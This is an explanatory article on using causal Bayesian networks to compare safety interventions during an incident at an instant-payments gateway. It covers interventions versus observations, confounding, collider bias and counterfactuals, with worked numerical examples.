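# Comparing Safety Interventions in a Causal Risk Model Under Current Evidence

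## The decision and the model behind it

Comparing safety interventions in a causal risk model means estimating how much each protective action available to a system's operators would lower the probability of a particular harm, given what they know at that moment. The method combines two older practices. Safety engineers draw diagrams of how accidents happen and the barriers against them, and statisticians use networks of probabilities to revise judgements as observations arrive. If the links in such a network are interpreted as cause and effect, it can help operators choose between several possible actions during an incident, when time is short.

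The example is an instant-payments gateway, the service through which a bank accepts, checks and answers payment orders within seconds. It runs in two regions, both carrying live traffic. During business hours, at peak load, engineers release a faulty change, perhaps a bad routing rule or a wrong timeout. The fault might do no harm on a quiet night, but under load the transaction queue grows, responses slow down, and client programs that time out resend their requests, which adds to the load. Engineers call this a retry storm. If it continues, the service fails partially, then completely, and payments go missing.

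The operators can roll back the change, which restores the previous version. They can shed traffic, refusing some incoming requests so that the system can finish the rest. Or they can isolate a region so that trouble there does not spread to the other.

Hermann and Lampesberger (2026) designed the scenario in *Hagenberg Risk Management Process (Part 2)* around the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance. In the scenario, the alarms go off late because high latency looks normal at a busy hour, and the operators roll back only after the incident has escalated. In April 2026, *Hagenberg Risk Management Process (Part 3)* (Hermann and Lampesberger, 2026) turned the scenario into a quantitative causal risk model and compared the three actions.

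### The bow-tie

The model starts from a bow-tie, a diagram that many industries use to set out a single risk. Threats are on the left, consequences are on the right, and the top event, the moment control is lost, is in the middle. Barriers sit along the paths between them. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM) Bowtie* (2022), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, distinguishes preventive barriers, which stop a threat from causing the top event, from recovery barriers, which stop the top event from growing into something worse. The left half comes from the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a breakdown, and the right half from the event tree, which starts at the breakdown and branches into its possible outcomes. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Where did bowtie come from*, the oil and gas industry developed this combination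 into a practical tool in the 1990s.

For the gateway, the threats are a faulty production change, a misconfigured route, weak checks before release, and peak load. The preventive barriers include configuration validation, tests, formal change approval, and a canary release, in which a new version first receives a small share of the traffic and is withdrawn automatically if problems appear. On the right-hand side, high latency leads to a retry storm, then to partial and complete unavailability, then to lost transactions. The barriers along that path are rollback, traffic shedding, queue protection, and regional isolation. Hermann and Lampesberger chose "service degradation under load" as the top event, the point at which the gateway can no longer hold its specified quality. If they had chosen a complete outage, most of the actions that interest the operators would have come too late to appear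 on the right-hand side.

ICAO acknowledges that the diagram assumes linear causation, deals with one top event at a time, and carries a significant risk of oversimplification, particularly for highly automated systems, and a payment gateway is one of these. Rostami, in a thesis on the safety of process plants, points out a further difficulty for use during an incident, which is that fault trees and event trees are static and cannot use live information from a plant to revise the probabilities. A bow-tie also cannot show that a barrier's chance of working depends on the top event itself. In one of Rostami's cases, an alarm fails with probability 0.0013 if escaping vapour catches fire, but with probability 0.225 if it does not.

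### From bow-tie to graph

Both difficulties go away if the modeller translates the bow-tie into a Bayesian network. This is a graph whose nodes are variables, each with a table of probabilities, and whose arrows never form a loop. Arrows in a Bayesian network need not be causal, but here they run from direct causes to their effects. A causal risk model is a Bayesian network that has causal arrows and contains barriers and harms.

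To translate the bow-tie into the graph, modellers turn each threat and each event into a variable with a short list of possible states. Each logical gate, such as "either of these is enough", becomes a variable whose value its inputs fully determine. Each barrier becomes its own variable, usually with the states "works" and "fails", and an arrow runs from it to the event it should suppress. The separate consequence paths merge into one variable with several end states. Modellers can then add causes that the bow-tie leaves out. Automatic rollback, for instance, may depend on whether the rollback pipeline is available, whether monitoring is healthy and whether the change is reversible. It may also need an intermediate state, "works, but delayed".

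In the gateway model, Faulty Change, Routing Misconfiguration and Peak Load Window all affect Service Degradation, while two barriers, Validation Gate and Canary Rollout, inhibit it. Service Degradation affects Queue Saturation, which affects High Latency, which affects Retry Storm. Traffic Shedding and Queue Protection act on this part of the chain. Regional Isolation and Automatic Rollback act later, on the severity of the final consequence. Some variables have two states. Queue Saturation has three (normal, elevated and critical), and the consequence has four (safe, degraded service, partial outage and transaction loss). Transaction loss is the target, the harmful outcome whose probability the operators want to lower.

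In this scenario, retries refill the queue that caused them, and a graph without loops cannot capture this. Hermann and Lampesberger acknowledge that their graph does not represent feedback over time, and they suggest extending it with dynamic Bayesian networks, which repeat the variables at successive moments.

The model stores its probabilities in conditional probability tables. A variable's table has one row for each combination of states of its direct causes, and each row gives the probabilities of the variable's own states, which add up to 1. For example, one row of the consequence's table gives the probability of transaction loss if the retry storm is sustained and both regional isolation and automatic rollback fail. Service Degradation has five direct causes in the description above, so its table has 32 rows if each cause has two states, and a sixth such cause would double that to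 64. For this reason, Hermann and Lampesberger advise adding a cause only where it clarifies the causal structure or where the later analysis needs it.

There are shortcuts. Hermann and Lampesberger describe one called noisy-OR, which gives each cause i a single number θᵢ, the probability that it would produce the event on its own:

P(event | causes present) = 1 − ∏ (1 − θᵢ), with the product taken over the causes that are present.

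A working barrier multiplies the result by a damping factor λ between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that θ is 0.5 for a faulty change and 0.2 for peak load. If both are present and the barrier fails, the probability of degradation is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A working canary release with λ = 0.25 reduces it to 0.15. The shortcut assumes that the causes act independently, which fits poorly here because load amplifies a fault in the gateway story that might otherwise go unnoticed. For a node like this one, the full table is larger but safer.

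Once every table is complete, the model fixes the probability of any complete state of affairs. It is the product of one entry from each table:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ P(Vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ).

### The safe state and the nodes that operators can set

The right-hand side of a bow-tie starts with the top event already under way. This suits an analyst planning for accidents, but not someone monitoring a live service, which works normally on almost every day of the year. If the consequence variable had only harmful states, their probabilities would have to add up to 1, and the model could not represent normal operation. Hermann and Lampesberger therefore add a state called "safe".

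The extra state was in use before their paper. Rostami explains it with a release of gasoline, which leads to a pool fire if it meets an ignition source and a vapour cloud if it does not. The bow-tie covers only these two outcomes, but the network also has to cover the combinations in which no gasoline escapes, so it needs a third state. That state can hold most of the probability. When Villa and Cozzani (2016) modelled a storage tank threatened by lightning in *Application of Bayesian Networks to Quantitative Assessment of Safety Barriers’ Performance*, "safe" had a probability of 0.952, and the two worst fires together had about 0.0002.

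Hermann and Lampesberger's other addition is to mark some barriers as "activation nodes", which operators can deliberately set as well as observe. In the gateway these include Canary Rollout, Automatic Rollback, Traffic Shedding and Regional Isolation. A status feed that reports rollback as working is evidence about the state of the system, whereas a decision to make rollback work is an intervention. The two require different calculations because an intervention overrides whatever would normally have determined the barrier's state. The marks are initially only labels, which give the software an unambiguous list of the actions it may compare.

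### Updating on evidence

Evidence, in this setting, means the observed states of some of the variables. To take it into account, the software keeps only those states of affairs that agree with the observations, adds up their probabilities and rescales them so that they total 1. For the target:

P(loss | evidence) = P(loss and evidence) / P(evidence).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of peak hours involve a faulty change, and that latency is high in 60% of those hours and 5% of the others. The probability of high latency with a faulty change is then 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, and the probability of high latency without one is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. Someone who sees high latency should therefore put the probability of a faulty change at 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.049), or about 0.20, which is ten times the starting figure but still far from certain. Following the model's arrows, this increase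 also raises the probabilities of degradation, outage and loss.

Updating can also be used to infer causes from effects. For example, Rostami built a network for a 2006 vapour fire at a plant in Bellwood, Illinois, which killed one person and injured two. When the consequence was set to the kind of fire that occurred, the most probable explanation was a joint failure of the pneumatic control unit, the infrared thermometer and the ventilation fan's belt, with a probability of only 0.244. Investigators had found a fault in the temperature control and a broken fan belt. This agreement doesn't test the method, because Rostami used the investigators' report to build the network.

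Hermann and Lampesberger work through three moments in a gateway incident. For each moment, the table gives the probability of each end state after the evidence for that moment is entered into the model.

| Situation | Evidence | Safe | Degraded service | Partial outage | Transaction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy but controlled | Load at its peak, queue normal, latency low, rollback ready for use | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
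| Becoming unstable | Faulty change, elevated queue, high latency, retries unclear | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Escalated | Queue critical, retry storm sustained, isolation and rollback both failing | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Peak load alone barely lowers the probability of "safe", which is useful because operators would soon ignore a monitor that treated every busy hour as a crisis. When the service becomes unstable, most of the probability that leaves "safe" goes to degraded service, and the probability of transaction loss is still only 0.03. In the escalated situation, a partial outage is the most likely end state, and the probability of transaction loss has risen ninefold. A plain alarm would be on in both the unstable and escalated situations, but the probabilities of the four end states let an operator tell them apart.

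### The published ranking

The baseline for the comparison is the escalated situation, in which the evidence gives transaction loss a probability of 0.27. Hermann and Lampesberger set each of three barriers to "works" in turn, leave the evidence unchanged, and read off the new probability. Automatic rollback lowers it to 0.18, traffic shedding to 0.12, and regional isolation to 0.09. Isolation therefore removes the most risk, two thirds, while rollback, the obvious remedy for a bad release, removes the least, one third.

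The order makes some sense, because by this stage the retry storm sustains itself and removing the original fault may no longer be enough. Hermann and Lampesberger make the general point that a rollback can be highly effective in one scenario and too late in another, and it could well rank first earlier in the chain of events. They do not claim that isolation is the best response to payment incidents in general.

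They call the numbers illustrative and say that the probabilities are not incident frequencies. They also state that the case study includes no benchmark, calibration study or comparison with other methods. The ranking demonstrates what such a model can produce once someone has filled in its tables. Oddly, two of the three actions set a barrier to "works" when the evidence has just recorded it as failing.

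Before acting on a ranking like this, an operator would need to know what it means to set a barrier to "works" while holding the rest of the evidence fixed, and what has to stay the same for 0.09 and 0.18 to be comparable. These numbers are illustrative, so the operator would also need a source for real estimates of how much a rollback or an isolated region reduces the chance of loss. Incidents in which operators tried one of these measures do not show that reduction directly.

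## Observing a barrier at work and setting it to work

The activation nodes mark the difference between evidence about a barrier and a decision to set it, but the labels alone do not determine what the software calculates. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper from 1994, illustrates the difference with a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but not if someone set it by hand. The rule for updating on evidence gives the same answer in both cases because its only input is the reading.

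The corresponding mistake at the payments gateway is to take the incidents with a rollback and treat the share that ended in lost transactions as the effect of rolling back. Engineers roll back when a fault looks bad, so a rollback in the log is also a sign of a bad fault.

### What do(X = x) removes

Take a graph with three variables: the severity of the fault (S), whether the operators roll back (R), and whether the gateway loses transactions (L). Severity affects both the decision to roll back and the loss, and the rollback affects the loss. This makes severity a confounder, a common cause of the intervention and the outcome. As before, the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one entry from each table:

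P(s, r, l) = P(s) × P(r | s) × P(l | s, r).

The middle factor describes the operators' habits, that is, how often they roll back faults of each severity. Suppose that management now orders a rollback in every incident. The habits no longer matter, but faults are as severe as they were and the gateway responds to a rollback as it did, so the other two factors stay. With do(R = r) as the notation for setting R to r from outside, the calculation becomes

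P(s, l | do(R = r)) = P(s) × P(l | s, r).

The same step works for any variable X in a larger graph. The modeller deletes X's own table from the product and fixes X at x in the tables that remain:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ), with the product taken over every variable except X.

This formula, called the truncated factorisation, holds for states in which X = x. All other states have probability 0. On the graph, deleting the table means removing the arrows into X. The arrows out of X stay because they represent the effects the operators want to know about.

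Pearl justifies the step by treating each table as a separate mechanism. An outside action overrides one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. This assumption about the world can fail. If engineers became careless about releases once rollback was compulsory, faults would become more severe and P(s) would have to change too.

The formula implies that an intervention on X can change the probabilities of X's direct and indirect effects, and nothing else. *Interventions and counterfactuals*, part of the documentation for the Bayesian network package bnlearn, gives an example in which two variables, X8 and X9, share a cause but do not influence each other. If an analyst observes an unusually high value of X8, the probability that X9 is below 3 is 0.13. If the analyst instead sets X8 to that value, the probability is 0.46, about what it was before X8 was observed.

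Software that can only update on evidence can still compute the effect of an intervention. Pearl gives X an additional direct cause, a switch with the states "idle" and "do(x)". While the switch is idle, X follows its usual probability table. When the switch is set to "do(x)", X equals x with certainty, and updating on that setting as ordinary evidence gives the effect of the intervention.

### A rollback that looks harmful

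Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of faults are severe, and that operators roll back 80% of severe faults and 20% of minor ones. A severe fault leads to lost transactions with probability 0.60 without a rollback and 0.40 with one. For a minor fault, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, so rollback helps in both groups. In 1,000 incidents, these figures give the following counts.

| | Severe faults | Minor faults | All faults |
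|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with rollback | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Losses among them | 96 | 7 | 103 |
| Incidents without rollback | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Losses among them | 36 | 56 | 92 |

In the last column, losses occurred in 103 of the 380 incidents with a rollback (27.1%) and in 92 of the 620 without one (14.8%). From these figures alone, rollback appears to nearly double the risk.

The truncated factorisation gives a different answer. If operators rolled back in every incident, the 300 severe faults would lead to 120 losses and the 700 minor faults to 35, for a total of 155 losses in 1,000 incidents. If they never rolled back, there would be 180 losses from severe faults and 70 from minor ones, for a total of 250.

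| Probability of loss | With rollback | Without rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in the records | 27.1% | 14.8% |
| After intervening | 15.5% | 25.0% |

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 63% of the incidents with a rollback involve a severe fault, against 10% of those without. A severe fault raises the probability of loss by far more than a rollback lowers it, so the incidents with a rollback end in loss more often. Rollback looks even worse in the logs when operators are better at spotting severe faults.

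The operators' current habits lead to 195 losses in 1,000 incidents. Requiring them to roll back every fault would prevent 40 of these losses, while a ban on rollbacks based on the raw records would add 55.

### The adjustment formula

The two rows of percentages come from almost the same calculation. An analyst can write the observed figure as an average over the two severities:

P(l | r) = Σ P(l | r, s) × P(s | r), with the sum taken over the values of s.

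With a rollback, this is 0.40 × 0.632 + 0.05 × 0.368 = 0.271. To obtain the effect of the intervention, the analyst takes the truncated factorisation for R and adds up its entries over the severities:

P(l | do(r)) = Σ P(l | r, s) × P(s).

This gives 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.155, which differs from the observed figure only in its weights. The observed figure weights each severity by its share of the incidents in which operators rolled back, while the interventional figure weights it by its share of all incidents. If operators tossed a coin to decide on a rollback, the two sets of weights would be equal, and the raw comparison would be correct.

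The second equation is the adjustment formula. Its right-hand side contains only quantities that an analyst can get from the records without running an experiment. This works because, as Pearl shows, once the direct causes of X are known, it makes no further difference whether X took its value on its own or because somebody set it. If severity is the only thing that influences both the rollback decision and the loss, the severe faults that were rolled back are a fair guide to what a rollback does to a severe fault.

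Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proposed using the diagram to check, before any calculation, whether the available assumptions are enough to obtain an effect from non-experimental data. If they are, the effect is identifiable. In this example, it is identifiable from records of severity, rollback and loss, but not without severity.

### Choosing what to adjust for

Real graphs have more than one variable that could be adjusted for, and adjusting for all of them is not safe. The back-door criterion tests whether a set of variables is suitable for adjustment. A back-door path is a route along the arrows, in either direction, that connects the action to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into the action. In the rollback example, the only back-door path goes from rollback to severity to loss. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*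 (2021) explains that such paths let information flow between the two variables in a way that is not causal. A set of variables meets the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the action affects.

The adjustment rule excludes effects of the action because adjusting for them can hide part of what the action does. Suppose an analyst compares only incidents that had the same latency ten minutes after the decision whether to roll back. If rollback prevents losses by lowering latency, then latency is a mediator, a variable through which the action works, and the comparison hides that benefit. A related problem arises when the action would change the evidence gathered during an incident.

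Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if the variable is a link in a chain on that path or a common cause of its two neighbours. If both neighbours point into the variable, it is a collider and already blocks the path. Holding a collider or one of its effects fixed opens the path.

Consider, with invented figures again, a gateway where rollback has no effect on losses at all. Half of the shifts have a cautious team, which rolls back 90% of faults. The other teams roll back 10%. Independently of this, the bank's settlement partner is unstable in half of the incidents. The probability of loss is 40% if the partner is unstable and 10% if it is stable. Staff open a priority ticket, before anyone decides on a rollback, if the team is cautious or the partner is unstable. The back-door path is

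Rollback ← Cautious team → Ticket ← Unstable partner → Loss.

The ticket is a collider, so it blocks the path, and the raw records correctly show a 25% probability of loss with or without a rollback. An analyst who adjusts for the ticket, a seemingly sensible control, would wrongly conclude that a rollback prevents more than a quarter of the losses, when it has no effect. Among incidents with a ticket, losses occur in 25.8% of those with a rollback and 37.3% of those without. Among incidents without a ticket, losses occur in 10% with or without a rollback. Weighting the two groups by size gives a loss probability of 21.8% with a rollback and 30.5% without.

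The association comes from reasoning by elimination. If there is a ticket and the team was not cautious, the partner must have been unstable. An incident with a ticket and no rollback therefore probably involves an unstable partner. An analyst who studied only incidents with tickets would make the same error without adjusting for anything, because selecting cases by a variable also holds it fixed. The remedy, which *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) gives for a graph of the same shape, is either not to adjust for the collider or to adjust for one of its two causes as well, such as the type of team.

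Because of the outline of the graph, this error is known as M-bias. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, give a small case in which the action does have an effect. Two hidden coin tosses influence the action and the outcome respectively, and a third variable records whether the tosses came out differently. The action raises the probability of the outcome by 0.16, but adjusting for the third variable reduces the estimate to 0.06. (They print both numbers with a minus sign, although the probabilities they list give a plus.)

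Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters in practice. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum advise adjusting for variables known before the treatment, but Pearl objects that some of them may be colliders. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) gives exact formulas for the size of the bias and cites simulations in which it is small in many realistic settings. Gorbach and colleagues call their own example extreme. So for the gateway, failing to adjust for severity is probably a worse mistake than adjusting for the ticket. Someone who has already drawn the graph has less reason to make either mistake, because they can check the criterion on the graph.

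Hermann and Lampesberger build this check into their software, which lists the smallest sufficient adjustment sets for a chosen pair of variables. For the effect of a faulty change on transaction loss, they suggest adjusting for variables such as peak load. But none of the arrows they describe points into Faulty Change, so there is no back-door path and no adjustment is necessary. Peak load would be a confounder if it also affected the chance of a faulty change, for instance because teams avoid releasing at busy hours. The software cannot determine whether it does, because that depends on the bank's release practice.

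### Interventions in engineering risk assessment

Safety engineers used Bayesian networks for years without distinguishing between observing a barrier at work and setting it to work. Ruiz-Tagle's dissertation, *Exploiting Causal Reasoning to Improve the Quantitative Risk Assessment of Engineering Systems*, describes the use of such networks for risk decisions as based solely on questions of the form "if we observe this, how likely is that?" In 2021, Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth described how to add interventions to the networks that risk analysts already build. They used the method to estimate how well new excavation practices would prevent outside excavators from damaging natural gas pipelines in the United States.

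Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth restated the method a year later in *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety* (2022). They use the truncated factorisation and distinguish the probability of damage when we observe an untrained excavator at work from the amount by which training the excavator would reduce the damage. A risk manager deciding whether to pay for training needs to know the reduction, but a network that only updates on evidence gives the probability.

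In their pipeline model, the regulatory district is a confounder. It influences both whether excavators know that they must announce their work and how well the locating service marks the buried pipes. Excavators who announce their work may therefore hit fewer pipes partly because they dig in districts with better markings. Setting "notification made" to "yes" removes the district's influence on notification, whereas filtering the records for excavations with a notification does not.

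The 2022 paper applies the model to a 2018 accident in Sun Prairie, Wisconsin, in which a drilling contractor struck a gas main and the explosion killed one person. The contractor had not given notice of the work and relied on markings made for another company. Given the conditions at the site, the model put the probability of hitting a pipe at 25.75%. With notification set to "yes", the probability was 10.39%. Both figures apply to this one accident, so they are not estimates of what notification achieves in general. They also rest on different evidence, because only the 10.39% was calculated using the fact that the drill hit the pipe.

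The dissertation describes the intervention study's results as unbiased, which is true if the graph is right. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues acknowledge that, in their later method, the model limits what an analyst can learn, and that an inaccurate causal model can miss mechanisms or background variables.

### When the arrows are wrong

In the rollback example, the conclusion depends on the direction of a single arrow. If the arrow between severity and rollback is reversed, so that rollback affects severity, the new graph fits the 1,000 incidents exactly as well as the old one, because P(s) × P(r | s) = P(r) × P(s | r). But no arrow now points into rollback, so do(R = r) removes no arrows and gives the raw figures, 27.1% and 14.8%. The same records therefore support rollback under one graph and count against it under the other. Leaving severity out of the graph also gives the raw figures.

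The reversed arrow may even be correct. If staff grade an incident's severity after it is over, the grade partly reflects whether the rollback worked, so adjusting for it means adjusting for an effect of the rollback. The analysis needs severity as it appeared to the operators when they decided whether to roll back.

Hermann and Lampesberger concede that a mathematically correct graph does not make up for conceptually wrong arrows, which matters for systems already in use. *An Uncertainty-Aware Resilience Micro-Agent for Causal Observability in the Computing Continuum* (2026) describes AURORA, a program that chooses recovery actions on small networked computers by removing the incoming arrows and comparing the results. Its probability tables are fitted to data, but its graph comes from domain knowledge and stays fixed through all trials, so better data would improve the tables without correcting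 a wrong arrow.

Some wrong arrows can be detected. A graph implies that certain variables carry no information about each other once others are known, and an analyst can compare these implications with experience. Such variables are called d-separated, meaning that every path between them is blocked. In the gateway model as described, peak load affects latency only through service degradation and the queue, so at a given state of the queue, latency should be the same at busy and quiet hours. If engineers know that it is not, the graph lacks an arrow, or perhaps a variable such as the load on a downstream service. Hermann and Lampesberger recommend this review before anyone interprets an effect. The review cannot help with the three-variable rollback graph, because every pair of variables is directly connected and there is no independence to test.

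*BayesInsights* (2026), which reports on Bayesian networks for software delivery at Bloomberg, lists three checks that practitioners rely on. They measure how well the network explains new data, with a penalty for complexity, refit it on resampled data to see which arrows keep reappearing, and ask experts whether the links make sense. The first two checks can expose a superfluous or unstable link, but they cannot settle an arrow's direction when both directions fit equally well. That judgment is left to the experts, who are often the people who drew the graph.

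It helps if teams have to state their causal assumptions early. *Causal Software Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that teams attach a short causal specification to each design decision, listing the outcomes, the candidate confounders and the allowed interventions. Its example is a policy for client retries that should reduce latency without raising the error rate. A list written before the first incident is harder to adjust to get a convenient result, and people who did not write it can challenge it. The paper gives no evidence that such specifications produce better causal graphs.

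A modeller who is unsure about an arrow can run the comparison under each plausible graph. If the actions rank the same under all of them, the doubt does not affect the decision. In the rollback example the ranking reverses, so somebody has to find out when the severity grade was logged.

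## What it means to hold the current evidence fixed

Hermann and Lampesberger compare their three actions "under identical evidence". Whether this comparison is fair depends on what the evidence is about. An operator may know something that the action cannot change, such as how severe the fault is, or something that it is supposed to change, such as the state of the transaction queue. The operator may also know that the barrier under consideration has already failed. Software that treats all of these observations alike can make a useful action look worthless, and in some cases its calculation has no answer.

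### Evidence that the action cannot affect

Pearl writes P(y | do(x), z) for the probability that Y = y when someone holds X at x from outside and observes Z = z. To calculate it, the modeller makes the intervention first and only then updates on the evidence:

P(y | do(x), z) = P(y, z | do(x)) / P(z | do(x)).

Because the intervention comes first, z is strictly an observation made after it, whereas operators observe before they act. The difference doesn't matter if Z is not an effect of X, since Z then has the same value before and after the intervention.

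The invented rollback example from the previous section illustrates this. There, 30% of faults were severe, and rolling back lowered the probability of loss from 0.60 to 0.40 for a severe fault and from 0.10 to 0.05 for a minor one. Suppose the operators cannot see a fault's severity directly, but an alarm goes off for 90% of severe faults and 20% of minor ones. Seeing the alarm raises the probability of a severe fault from 0.30 to 0.66, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 0.05.

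| Probability of loss | With rollback | Without rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on | 28.0% | 42.9% |
| Alarm off | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| Alarm unknown | 15.5% | 25.0% |

A rollback prevents about 15 losses in every 100 incidents with an alarm, but only about 6 in every 100 without one. A comparison that ignored the alarm would lead to the same advice in both situations, with the same confidence.

Pearl uses the same quantity to evaluate a rule that ties the action to the evidence, such as "roll back if the alarm is on". The modeller takes the probability of loss under the prescribed action for each state of the alarm, then averages these probabilities, weighted by how often each state occurs. The alarm is on in 41% of incidents, so the rule gives 0.41 × 0.280 + 0.59 × 0.125 = 0.189. This is better than never rolling back (0.250) and worse than always rolling back (0.155), because in this example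 a rollback always helps and has no downside. Pearl adds that a rule can be harder to evaluate from records than a fixed action, since updating on the evidence may create new dependencies between the action and the outcome, as the priority ticket did in the previous section.

### Evidence on something the action works through

Traffic shedding prevents losses by shortening the queue. Suppose it works only this way, and the probability of loss is 0.5 if the queue is critical and 0.05 if it is not. An operator who enters "queue critical" as evidence and then compares shedding with doing nothing gets 0.5 for both. In effect, the operator has asked how likely a loss is if they shed traffic and the queue stays critical anyway. The queue is a mediator, so holding it fixed removes the whole effect of the action.

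The error is harder to notice if the evidence is only a symptom of the mediator. Suppose the queue is critical with probability 0.3 with shedding and 0.9 without it. Latency is high in 90% of cases with a critical queue and in 10% of the others. If the operator enters "latency high" instead of the queue's state, the model gives a probability of loss of 0.41 with shedding and 0.49 without it. Shedding appears to help a little, and the operator cannot tell from the output that the true benefit is three times as large.

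It is three times as large because the probabilities without any evidence on the queue or its symptoms are

with shedding: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185

without shedding: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455.

The operators do know that the queue is critical, though, and they should not have to throw that knowledge away. But the model uses one variable for both the current queue, which the operators see on their screens and cannot change, and the queue a few minutes from now, which shedding reduces.

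The remedy is time-slicing, in which the modeller gives each changing variable a separate copy for each moment. The modeller enters the evidence on "queue now". "Queue next" depends directly on "queue now" and the decision to shed, and the loss depends on "queue next". This keeps the evidence in the model and preserves the effect of shedding. If the 0.3 and 0.9 above are the probabilities that a queue that is critical now will still be critical in a few minutes, then 0.185 and 0.455 are the correct answers for an operator looking at a critical queue.

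More generally, splitting the variables in this way places everything the operators have observed before the action, so none of it can be an effect of the action, and P(y | do(x), z) again gives a valid comparison. Time-slicing also lets the modeller draw the loop that the gateway graph had to leave out, because retries in one time slice can lengthen the queue in the next without any arrow pointing backwards.

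In return, the model needs persistence assumptions, which a static model does not have. They state how likely each condition is to last from one moment to the next. Peak load will probably continue until the end of the busy period, and a faulty change stays in place until someone removes it, but a queue may clear by itself. Balke and Pearl (1994) point out in *Counterfactual Probabilities* that a static Bayesian network contains no model of persistence, so it cannot settle which known facts should survive a change. Pearl also notes that actions that destroy the conditions that allowed them need networks with a time index. Shedding is such an action if the operators' rules permit it only while the queue is critical.

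Persistence assumptions can matter as much as the effect of the action. In the example, a critical queue stays critical with probability 0.9 if left alone and 0.3 after shedding, so the benefit of shedding is 0.45 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.27. If the first probability were 0.4 instead, the benefit would be 0.45 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.045, a sixth as much, even though shedding would work exactly as before.

The published gateway ranking runs into this problem. The evidence in the escalated situation includes a critical queue and a sustained retry storm, and in the graph that Hermann and Lampesberger describe, shedding acts on the part of the chain that contains both. In their sample question to experts, the probability of transaction loss depends on the retry storm, regional isolation and automatic rollback. If those are the only direct causes, the evidence fixes all three, and shedding cannot change the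 probability of loss. Yet they report that shedding lowers it from 0.27 to 0.12. Either the model has an arrow from shedding to the consequence that the description omits, or the software does not hold all the evidence fixed. Anyone who builds such a tool has to choose between these two approaches.

### Evidence that contradicts the action

In the same situation, the evidence is that isolation and rollback both failed, and ranking them then means setting each to "works". Once rollback is set to "works", "rollback fails" has probability zero in the altered model, so the formula for P(y | do(x), z) divides zero by zero. Hermann and Lampesberger do not explain how they resolve this, and there are at least three ways to do it.

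The simplest approach is to drop the contradictory evidence. The analyst deletes "rollback fails", keeps everything else, and sets rollback to "works". If the consequence has the three direct causes named above, this means reading a different row of its table. The baseline of 0.27 comes from the row for a sustained storm with both barriers failing, 0.18 from the row in which only rollback works, and 0.09 from the row in which only isolation works. These numbers are valid and show how much a working barrier would be worth at this stage. But deleting the failure also discards the evidence it gave about the state of the system. In a model where the cause of the failure also affects losses in other ways, the answer would be too optimistic.

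An operator whose rollback has failed during an incident can try again or roll back by another route, but cannot make the failed attempt succeed. A model of this choice has separate variables for the failed attempt and the next one, and keeps the failure in the evidence. Suppose that in 10% of incidents the rollback tooling is broken and every attempt fails, and that otherwise an attempt works 90% of the time. The first attempt then works with probability 0.81. If it fails, the probability that the tooling is broken rises from 0.10 to 0.53, and a second attempt works with probability 0.43. If broken tooling recovers between attempts half of the time, the second attempt works with probability 0.66, so here too the result depends on an assumption about persistence.

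The last way to read the question is literally, as asking how this incident would have gone if the rollback had worked. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) uses the word "counterfactual" only for questions like this, in which the evidence and the intervention may contradict each other. In its example, someone who has seen that the sprinkler was on and the ground was slippery asks about the case in which the sprinkler was off. This is often the natural question for an investigator who wants to learn from an incident, so a review after the event may use counterfactuals. But an operator can't go back and make the first attempt succeed, so a live comparison of actions should model the next attempt.

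### What would have happened in this incident

*A Ladder of Causal Distances* (Peyrard and West, 2020) distinguishes interventional questions from counterfactual ones. Interventional questions are about what generally happens after an action, while counterfactual questions are about how a particular case would have turned out under a different action, given what actually happened in that case.

Pearl answers a counterfactual question in three steps:

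1. Update the background. The evidence changes the probabilities of the conditions that were in place before the action.
2. Change the action. The analyst sets it to the imagined value and removes the arrows into it.
3. Predict. The analyst calculates the outcome with the changed action and the updated background.

In some of the invented incidents, the operators did not roll back and the gateway lost transactions. An investigator who does not know how severe the fault was in one of these incidents wants to know how likely the loss would have been with a rollback. Of the 92 incidents of this kind, 36 had a severe fault, so the first step raises the probability of a severe fault from 0.30 to 0.39. The second step sets rollback to "yes". The third step calculates the probability of loss as 0.39 × 0.40 + 0.61 × 0.05, or about 0.19. This is higher than the 0.155 for incidents in general, because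 an incident that ended in loss is more likely than average to have had a severe fault.

In a large model, the updating step takes a lot of computation. The background conditions may be independent at the start, but the evidence usually makes them dependent on one another, so the software has to store the probabilities of their combinations. Balke and Pearl introduced the twin network to avoid this. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how the analyst duplicates the model so that one copy represents the real world, the other represents the imagined one, and both depend on the same background variables. The analyst then enters the evidence in the real copy, makes the intervention in the imagined copy and reads off the outcome there. A standard program for Bayesian networks can do all of this in one pass.

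A twin network removes the contradiction by using two rollback variables, one in the real half, where rollback failed, and one in the imagined half, where it works. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) requires this separation for the method to apply, so the observation and the intervention must belong to different copies of the variable. The halves are connected only through the shared background, which *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) identifies as what relates the actual outcome to the imagined one. Sharing the background is also a strong persistence assumption, since it treats every background condition as identical in both halves.

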